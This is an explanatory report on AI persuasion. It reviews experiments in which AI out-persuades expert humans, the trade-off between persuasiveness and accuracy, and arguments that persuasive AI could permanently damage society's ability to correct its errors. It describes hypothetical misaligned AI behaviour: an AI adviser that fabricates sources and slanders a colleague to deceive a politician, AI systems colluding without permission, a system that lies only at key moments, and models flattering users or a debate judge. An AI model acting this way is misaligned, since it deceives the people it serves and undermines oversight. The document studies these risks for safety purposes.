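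AI companies are already using AI to lead some of their research, although the question is not settled. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The figure also does not measure how well Claude would judge the safety of its own successor.

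## Superhuman persuasion and how far AI has come towards it

Researchers have tested whether AI systems change people's minds in experiments with tens of thousands of people, whereas nobody can safely test whether an AI system would seize power. The results are easy to misread because people use "superhuman persuasion" to mean very different things. Some mean persuading better than most humans, and others mean persuading better than the best humans. A third group means being able to make nearly anyone believe nearly anything, which is better called near-irresistible persuasion.

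AI systems have out-persuaded both ordinary people and experts in typed conversations. Nobody has shown near-irresistible persuasion, and beating the experts doesn't come close to showing it, because people could still resist a system that persuades better than any human.

### How people have used the phrase

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's plan for tracking catastrophic risks, graded the persuasive ability of AI models on four levels. A "medium" model matched a typical opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "high" model was as effective as "a country-wide change agent", which is a vague standard. A "critical" model would be close to irresistible, able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. An AI that beats experts in private conversation is past "medium", but it would also need an audience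 to change a country.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, argued that OpenAI dropped persuasion because it thought the harms were "mundane and reversible", and that they were unlikely to stay that way.

Some writers use terms such as "superpersuasive" loosely. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that debates policy. An AI judge ruled that it won 85 per cent of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, and five debate coaches also preferred its arguments to human-written ones. These results suggest that the program debates well, but the tests didn't measure whether anybody changed their mind.

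The ambiguity also makes forecasts hard to judge. Roush and colleagues cite a 2023 prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He was arguably right if he meant that AI would be more persuasive than experts in a text conversation, but the evidence so far doesn't support the prediction if he meant near-irresistible persuasion.

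### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with either an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. An effect of 10 points means people ended up agreeing 10 points more, on average, than they would have after a neutral chat.

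The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to argue from facts and evidence. They faced several groups of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
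| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The tournament had started with 1,154 people and run for four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and for bonuses that depended on how they did against the AI.

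Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their old conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The table understates the effect of coaching on the gap, because its last row uses only the AI's results from the coaching experiment. By the same measure, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.

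The researchers found no individual persuader who did as well as the AI, even though averages can hide exceptional people. The highest of their 318 estimates for individuals was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI.

This is strong evidence that AI can out-persuade experts in text. It is less certain that these experts were the best human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the listener already knows and trusts. The chat program also slowed the human persuaders down because they couldn't paste in prepared material or type while waiting for a reply, and speed mattered a great deal.

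### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

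The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

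The AI therefore seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had suggested other advantages: AI could write many drafts and choose the best, would never tire, had no reputation to protect, and could play whatever role suited the listener. Tiredness, at least, can't explain these results, because the human persuaders did not get worse from one conversation to the next.

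The number of claims can't be the full explanation, however. Judging by the coaching figures, the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation after being coached, yet they did as well as an AI making 12. They may have chosen better claims or used them better. The experiment also changed the length of the AI's replies, their speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of these mattered.

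Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) give another reason for caution in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They compared telling models simply to persuade with telling them to persuade using information. In their first experiment, the instruction to use information made three of the four models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Whether more information helps seems to depend on how well the model uses it.

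### Getting people to act

People can agree with an argument without acting on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with an AI that stuck to a neutral subject, or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

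Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and its donors gave more. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes a lead of 10.8 pence, which comes from the first version of the paper.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that changing opinions and prompting action are different skills. In the study, AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking with the AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

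The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI was therefore mostly getting sympathetic people to do something easy, which is far from making them act against their interests.

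### More persuasive, less accurate

If people respond to the number of claims, it matters whether those claims are true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample of claims, the AI's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

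Overall, the checker rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. With GPT-4.5, it fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and about 13 percentage points less accurate.

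The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training in their study would change opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 in the average setting. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average setting.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy also didn't always hold. Among models that had all received the same basic training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

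But listeners give a persuader little reason to be accurate. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that it had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned something was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so accuracy depends largely on whoever builds and instructs the model.

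### Whether larger models persuade more

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 points. The pattern was clear among models with the same later training, but size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies had trained further in different ways. The newer version of GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two were probably the same size. That is more than the researchers would expect to gain from making a model a hundred times larger.

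They also trained for persuasion directly, teaching one model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most and having another model send that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive AI without a large company's help. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have feared most, added less than half a point on average.

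Newer commercial models seem to be more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. An earlier study found that AI was about as persuasive as human campaign messages. In an experiment from August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that conversations with newer models increased the share of Americans who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. (These figures count people who changed sides, so they can't be compared with shifts on a 100-point scale.) The videos lasted a minute at most and weren't interactive, so part of the AI's advantage may come from conversation itself. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg's team, chatting with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

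### How long the effects last

One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their expert experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

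A single conversation with today's AI therefore has only a small lasting effect on people's beliefs. An election campaign might need an effect to last only until polling day, but anyone hoping to change people's beliefs permanently would have to keep talking to them.

### What the experiments leave out

Researchers know little about how repeated conversations with an AI affect its persuasiveness. The effects might build up, or people might learn to discount what the AI says. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers a dataset for studying this question, drawn from conversations in which people discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks.

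The participants were also unusual in having agreed to take part in paid surveys. Outside a study, most people would probably not spend 14 minutes discussing tax or immigration with a chatbot. In the 2025 study, people stayed for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two and kept their fee, but they had already set the time aside. Every conversation was also in text, where a good canvasser can't use voice, facial expressions or manner to persuade.

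Few participants had much at stake in the policy proposals. Voters care more about presidential candidates, and AI seems to change their views of candidates less. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison with the policy results, but a smaller effect is what one would expect if people defend the opinions they care about.

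Participants also heard only one side, whereas in politics and in court somebody usually argues the other. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, raise the possibility that AI messages for opposing sides will cancel out. That might protect people if both sides had equally good systems and equal access to the audience, but it would not help someone who gets all their advice from one AI, or a public that hears from several systems with a shared interest in misleading it.

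### What would show near-irresistible persuasion

The usual measure, an average change in opinion, does not show how many people changed their minds. A rise of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people switched sides completely. The share of opponents who became supporters is a more useful measure. In the first two expert experiments, 48 per cent of those who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. That is a large lead, but about half the opponents were not won over, and the debaters had picked these proposals because they expected to argue them well.

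An AI with near-irresistible persuasion would be easy to detect. Researchers currently need thousands of participants because the effects they measure are small. But if an AI convinced all of 59 randomly chosen people, that would be good evidence of a success rate above 95 per cent, since an AI with a rate of exactly 95 per cent would do this less than one time in twenty.

The hard part would be choosing what to persuade participants of. The beliefs would have to include some that people firmly reject, some that they can easily check, and some that would make them lose money or friends. For each participant, a coin toss should decide whether the AI argues for or against a claim. If it could convince half the participants that the claim was true and the other half that it was false, the evidence for the claim couldn't explain its success. Participants would need to be free to leave, look things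 up, ask people they trust and hear from a rival AI. Researchers would have to check months later whether participants still held the new belief.

They would also have to rule out other kinds of influence. Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. This includes open argument and hidden manipulation, but not coercion. An AI that got its way by threatening or paying people would be dangerous without being persuasive.

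Ethics boards are unlikely to approve the full experiment, because it would harm participants if it worked. Researchers could use harmless false beliefs instead and correct them afterwards, but the correction would have to be at least as persuasive as the AI.

### The case for a ceiling

There are good reasons to doubt that persuasive ability can keep rising until nobody can resist it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite influential theories of communication according to which human psychology sets hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. Their own results also show diminishing returns, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding 1.6 points. At that rate, another 13 points would take more than a hundred million times as much computing power.

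Extra information has diminishing returns too. Going from 12 claims to 37 increased the AI's effect by about 4 points. If each further tripling did the same, doubling the effect would take more than a thousand claims in one conversation, which is more than anyone could read. Both calculations extrapolate present trends a long way, but they suggest that the method the AI used to beat the debaters won't by itself lead to near-irresistible persuasion.

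To persuade people, an AI also has to reach them and hold their attention. Websites can require proof that a user is human, and people can end a conversation whenever they like. People may also come to distrust anything they recognise as written by AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive.

People who expect AI to become much more persuasive often point out that salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each have a remarkable effect on some listeners and none on others. An AI that could imitate whichever of them would work on a particular person might succeed with most people, even if it were no better than the best human in any single case. This is a reasonable argument that AI could become far more persuasive than any one human. However, it assumes that the AI can tell which approach will work on whom, and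 the tiny gains from personalisation suggest that present systems can't. The argument also doesn't show that every listener is vulnerable to some persuader, or on every subject.

The 2025 experiments probably didn't reach the limit of training for persuasion either. The selection system could choose only among replies written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect that a wider choice would have worked better. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, might also find methods that no human has tried. Jones and Bergen compare this with programs that play Go better than the people who built them. But a Go program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, while training an AI to persuade requires data on how real people respond. Other AI models can partly replace people in this training, since their judgements of what is persuasive agree fairly well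 with human ones.

A low limit on how persuasive AI can become might not prevent serious harm. *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that a modest advantage over humans would be enough to matter. A few percentage points can decide a close election, and an AI seeking more power might need to convince only a few people in the right positions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI wins over a dictator by offering technological or political advantages in return, though this is closer to a trade than to persuasion.

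People might also do what an AI says because it is usually right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* considers systems that outperform humans at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. A critic replied that the main problem with such systems is how to make advisers that people can safely defer to, and that the word "persuasion" draws attention to the wrong thing. The critic has a point about the word, but the distinction makes a limit on persuasion less reassuring, because people's resistance to argument doesn't limit how far they will follow an adviser that has been right every time they could check.

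## How persuasion could damage human judgement beyond repair

Persuasive AI would be most dangerous if it stopped people from noticing mistakes. Somebody usually notices a mistake eventually, for example when a patient gets a second opinion, a rival laboratory repeats an experiment, or a newspaper finds out that a minister lied.

Epistemic damage is harm to the means people use to find and correct their mistakes. These include personal skills, such as weighing evidence, and institutions, such as a free press, courts, universities and opposition parties. A society can believe many false things without this kind of damage. Medieval Europeans were wrong about the causes of most diseases, but their descendants were still able to discover them.

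The opposite can also happen. Suppose everyone relied on an AI that always gave correct answers, and forgot how to check them. Nearly all their beliefs would be true, but if the AI started getting things wrong, nobody would know.

Too much distrust could also damage people's judgement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that once AI can argue well for any view, people may become stubborn and suspicious of all arguments. This would make them hard to deceive, but also hard to correct when they are wrong.

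### The argument and where it came from

The case for lasting damage has five steps:

1. Decision-makers come to rely on AI advice because it is usually right.
2. A misaligned AI misleads them on the few points that matter to its aims.
3. Their other sources of information come to depend on the same AI systems.
4. As a result, nobody corrects the error.
5. Something makes this failure permanent.

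Without the fifth step, the result might still be a disaster, but people could eventually recover from it.

Early versions of the argument were mostly about people using AI to persuade one another. In 2020, Kokotajlo described news feeds that choose what people see, chatbots that keep them talking, and coaches that listen to a conversation and suggest what to say next. He expected these tools to improve gradually and defences against them to improve too, so society's judgement would get somewhat worse but not collapse. He thought this mattered because a society that is worse at solving problems in general will be worse at noticing the dangers of AI. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem was more important than alignment.

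Kokotajlo compared ideologies to species competing for territory. Those with the best persuasion tools would keep their believers and win over other people's, leaving fewer, stronger ideologies, each with less internal disagreement.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes argued that ideologies already succeed partly by spreading themselves aggressively, but that their spread is limited because people pass ideas on imperfectly and facts sometimes contradict false ones. Persuasive AI could weaken both limits. At worst, humanity might split into groups that can no longer talk to one another, or live under authoritarian governments that never fall.

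Barnes also explained how an AI could have lasting influence even though the effect of a single conversation fades within months. It only has to persuade people to trust it more than their other sources and to return to it before the effect wears off. She described an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that people also believe it about things they can't check, and let it filter their news. She gave a 30 per cent chance that such assistants would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called her probabilities "very made-up numbers".

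She guessed that persuasion, as a problem separate from alignment, was about a tenth as dangerous as the usual alignment failures, but thought that persuasion across society might play a significant part in a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble alignment failures. The two figures are consistent because the size of the risk from persuasion depends on whether one counts a misaligned AI that persuades its way to power as a case of persuasion or of misalignment.

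### The politician and the slandered adviser

Cody Rushing (2026), in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, applies the argument to a misaligned AI that gives advice. In a hypothetical case, a busy politician has a longtime human adviser and an AI that is better than people at every remote job. The AI falsely tells her that the adviser is secretly undermining her.

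Over the next month, other sources seem to back up what the AI told her. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and is leaving a lot to his own AI. A think tank's report, with compelling graphs, shows that his advice on foreign policy has been consistently misguided. Constituents fill her inbox with demands for action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for the evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available.

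The AI has fabricated the report and some of the emails, and algorithms have amplified the real ones. The politician thinks several sources agree, but they all lead back to the same AI.

She also remembers the last time she ignored the AI's advice. She dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs while her approval rating collapsed, so trusting the AI now seems to her like the responsible thing to do.

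Rushing argues that it is a mistake to picture persuasion as a salesman's pitch. An AI might tell a politician something slightly outlandish about a colleague. She benefits from believing the AI, and has no special reason to suspect this claim, because the AI has told her many surprising things that turned out to be true. To persuade her, the AI doesn't need the power to make her believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

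The example depends on some pessimistic assumptions, which Rushing states openly: developers can't train the AI to be honest, different AI systems may work together, and nobody has put safeguards in place. The damage it describes is also far from permanent, because if the politician dismisses a good adviser, her successor can hire another one.

### Relying on AI because it is usually right

Governments are adopting AI. Rushing points out that in January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. But officials who have access to an AI won't necessarily do what it says.

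The best evidence about how people treat AI advice comes from ordinary users. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, using software that summarises them while protecting users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, and ones in which users let the AI make moral judgements or personal decisions for them.

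Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even at a rate of one in ten thousand, 800 million conversations would include 80,000 such cases, and ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million users a week.

Some of the conversations show people giving up their judgement almost completely. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and appeared to send them with little or no change. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Claude sometimes confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution, or told them that someone in their life was toxic or abusive. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages it had written, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

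Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

The ratings weaken one reason for optimism. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to favour honest and reliable AI because users will prefer it. People may well want honesty, but a company that trains its AI on their immediate reactions could end up rewarding flattery. Barnes predicted something similar in 2021, imagining assistants that learn to give good arguments for whatever the user already thinks and bad ones for the other side.

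The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they couldn't see what happened in users' lives afterwards. Their findings are also weak evidence about politicians, who have staff and opponents to challenge them. But the findings do show that some people will readily let an AI judge for them, even when it isn't trying to make them.

### A few well-placed lies

A misaligned adviser could be right nearly all the time and still do serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives 1,000 pieces of advice in a year, of which ten are honest mistakes and three are lies. It is right 98.7 per cent of the time. If the politician's staff thoroughly check 50 pieces of advice at random, the chance that they examine at least one of the lies is

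1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.14

or about 14 per cent. Even if they find one, it will probably look like another honest mistake.

The staff would do better to check the 50 most important pieces of advice. This would work against an AI that lied only about obviously important matters, as long as the staff had independent evidence to check against. It would work less well if a lie's importance became clear only later. Rushing thinks that the decisions an AI influences could be catastrophic together even if no single one is. The AI could also mislead people without lying, by emphasising some evidence and leaving out the rest.

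A commenter on Rushing's post replied that democracies already cope with advisers like this. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field, or let their politics affect their advice. Politicians trust them too much or too little, sometimes with bad results, but this hasn't destroyed democracy. The commenter expected AI advice to cause similar problems unless the world became so complicated that leaders couldn't follow events even with rival advisers. The commenter also thought AI companies were unlikely to let their systems give unrestricted answers to the most important questions, such as whether AI is misaligned.

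Rushing answered that a misaligned human adviser can reach only a few decision-makers, who still mostly judge for themselves whether to believe him. An AI could advise many of them at once and would also summarise their documents and conversations, making it more like an adviser, an executive assistant and a newspaper combined. The commenter then agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to the most capable systems on every strategic question.

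The comparison with human advisers is reassuring as long as their biases differ, because the danger depends more on how many advisers share a bias than on how biased any one of them is. A general who exaggerates a military threat has to argue with a finance minister who wants to save money. If both get their analysis from the same AI, they may make the same mistake and take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

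### Whether other sources would correct the error

Independent records can expose an AI's mistake even after officials have repeated it. Another commenter on Rushing's post mentioned a case from England in which police helped justify keeping an Israeli football club's fans away from a match by citing a previous visit to Britain that an AI had made up. People could discover the error because records of past matches existed independently of the AI, and the police chief had to apologise.

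Correction gets harder if journalists, courts and opposition researchers all use the AI that made the mistake. A rival AI could help, but it would have to detect the lie, be disposed to expose it, and have some way to reach the person concerned. The agents in the attack on Hugging Face cooperated without permission, so people can't assume that separate AI systems will check one another. Even if the politician saw two systems argue, she might dismiss it as the kind of disagreement AI systems sometimes have. Rushing also expects leaders who distrust AI to move more slowly and lose out to those who trust it.

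All this would matter less if the truth were naturally more persuasive than lies. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. But the experiment showed only that AI could help people towards the truth, because the researchers did not ask GPT-4 to argue for the theories.

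In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The researchers' fact-checking system rated 91 per cent of the theories as false.

| AI model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
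|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

When the AI was free to lie, arguing against a conspiracy theory was not clearly more persuasive, on average, than arguing for one. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary version also tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. Participants thought the AI that promoted conspiracies gave better arguments and more new information than the one that opposed them, and was no more biased. They also came away with more trust in AI.

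Telling the AI to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. These results are encouraging for anyone who controls how an AI behaves, but a misaligned AI might ignore the instruction.

On some other measures, arguing against conspiracy theories had more effect than arguing for them. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguing against the theories greatly improved the practice social media posts that people wrote, while arguing for them had little effect on the posts. Misled participants might therefore have spread fewer of their new beliefs than their answers suggested.

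After the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them and used another AI conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment. One participant who thought the government might be spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49 per cent confidence to 99 per cent after the first conversation, and then to 10 per cent after the correction.

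This is good evidence that people can recover from being misled by AI. But the correction came straight away, and the participants knew that somebody had tricked them. A politician with a dishonest AI adviser would get no such warning. It is also unclear whether the person who went from 99 to 10 per cent regained good judgement or just believed whichever AI spoke last.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, focused on whether AI debaters believe what they argue rather than whether it is true. They tested AI debate, a proposed way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge chooses between them. Proponents of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

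The researchers asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, and kept 145 questions that every model answered consistently even when the wording changed. The models then argued both for and against their own views to another AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they seemed to believe.

That is mildly good news, since a lying AI might be at a disadvantage against an honest one. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's views as clearer and more relevant. When the models could choose a side, they also often abandoned their own view for one they expected the judge to like.

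Sincere arguments may have had an advantage because they often matched the judge's existing view. In the debates, the judge favoured the same answer to a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing, and many AI models may have similar moral views. No humans judged the debates, and the questions had no agreed answers, so Carro and colleagues couldn't test whether debate helps people find the truth.

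In the same study, when the models took turns, the judge usually favoured the one that spoke second. An AI that summarises everything a politician reads would nearly always speak last, so it could have the same advantage.

### What could make the damage permanent

Societies have recovered from terrible errors, though often slowly. The false story that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals lasted for centuries, and belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that fascism lost because of a war, not arguments. This is a reason to doubt that true beliefs prevail on their own, but it also shows that a government can control what its own people hear and still fall to outsiders who believe something else.

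Permanence is a demanding standard. If a society has a 2 per cent chance each year of correcting a serious error, the chance that the error lasts a century is

0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.13

or about 13 per cent. For an error to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly chance of correction would have to be only about 0.07 per cent. It isn't enough for AI to make recovery less likely. It would have to remove nearly everything that has helped people recover in the past, including foreign rivals, practical failures, dissenters, and new generations who question what their parents believed.

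People who let AI do their thinking may get worse at it. Not every lost skill matters. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have satellite navigation. Losing the ability to weigh evidence would be much more serious, because people need it to notice that something has gone wrong.

Propaganda in the past rarely took this ability away completely. Someone who believed the government's lies about foreigners still had to judge whether a neighbour was honest or a field was ready to harvest. If an AI made those judgements too, people would get less practice. But children have to learn these skills anyway, so a later generation could recover them if it had books, teachers and a reason to try. Competition might remove that reason, since anyone who stopped to think would fall behind those who did not. Losing these skills would slow recovery,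 but seems unlikely to prevent it permanently on its own.

A generation could grow up learning from one source. In one of Barnes's scenarios, authoritarian governments use AI tutors to teach an ideology and study which methods work best over several years. Parents in democracies might choose tutors that share their politics. Barnes cites a 2016 finding that about 40 per cent of people in the United States would be upset if their child married someone from the other party.

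Governments have long used schools for propaganda, but children have also heard from grandparents, friends and teachers who privately disagreed. An AI that was tutor, companion and news service from early childhood could crowd these people out. In Barnes's less alarming middle scenario, AI tutors are not much better at indoctrination than ordinary schools, although replacing dissenting teachers makes it slightly more effective. Different families might also choose different tutors, which would divide society but leave some people outside each group who could see its mistakes. Indoctrination would be much harder to escape if everyone relied on the same source.

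**The removal of dissenters.** Recovery usually starts with someone who disagrees. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help governments find dissenters through surveillance and lie detection. A commenter on Barnes's post imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper, so that one censor could do the work of hundreds or thousands.

Automated censorship removes a weakness of earlier regimes, which needed many human censors and informers, any of whom might lose faith or let something through. An AI could also get rid of dissenters without a government ordering it. The AI that slandered the adviser made the politician distrust the person most likely to tell her she was wrong. Still, removing dissenters in one country leaves those abroad, so the damage could become permanent only if dissenters were removed almost everywhere or the regime defeated everyone else.

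**Locked-in laws and AI values.** Regimes have found it hard to keep their supporters loyal, and new leaders often change direction. A government run by AI could avoid both problems by saving a perfectly loyal system and replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies when necessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to how scriptures and constitutions help institutions survive for centuries. Unlike a constitution, which people can reinterpret, a fixed AI might keep enforcing its original interpretation. Two countries could also make a treaty that AI enforced indefinitely, even if both came to regret it.

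This mechanism is the most likely to be permanent because it doesn't depend on people staying confused. Suppose a misaligned AI persuades governments to hand the enforcement of a bad law to machines that nobody can change. Ten years later, people might have excellent judgement again and understand exactly what they did wrong, but still be unable to stop the machines from enforcing the law.

The other mechanisms are more dangerous together. Lost skills make people dependent on one source, children who know only that source are less likely to become dissenters, and a government without dissenters may find it easier to lock in its laws. A world government would add to the danger because no foreign rival could defeat it or show its citizens another way to live.

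Barnes thought there was probably a point of no return, because once highly persuasive AI is widespread, whoever controls it can also take over any effort to certify which systems are truthful. But if people adopt trustworthy AI first, they can use it to filter out manipulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably improve human reasoning overall, because it could check facts, point out manipulative arguments and build a public record of accurate forecasts. Such a record takes time to build, so it would help most if people started before they had to rely on it. Even then, the record would be weak protection against a misaligned AI that forecast honestly for years and lied only when it mattered.

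### A well-meaning AI with a mistaken ethics

An AI could also do permanent damage by sincerely persuading people of something false. Suppose a well-meaning AI becomes convinced that the best future is one filled with simple digital minds that feel constant mild pleasure, and that human lives are a waste of resources. It explains its reasoning so well that everyone agrees. The AI hasn't lied, threatened anyone or sought power for itself. If it is wrong, people might willingly give up nearly everything of value, even though the failure would be closer to honest error than to misalignment.

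Ethics is especially vulnerable to this because nobody has a reliable way to check the answers. Yudkowsky's objection about alignment research also applies to ethics, since an AI may learn only to convince philosophers if they grade its arguments. A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* thought philosophy was probably the subject where training an AI to persuade is easiest relative to training it to explain correctly.

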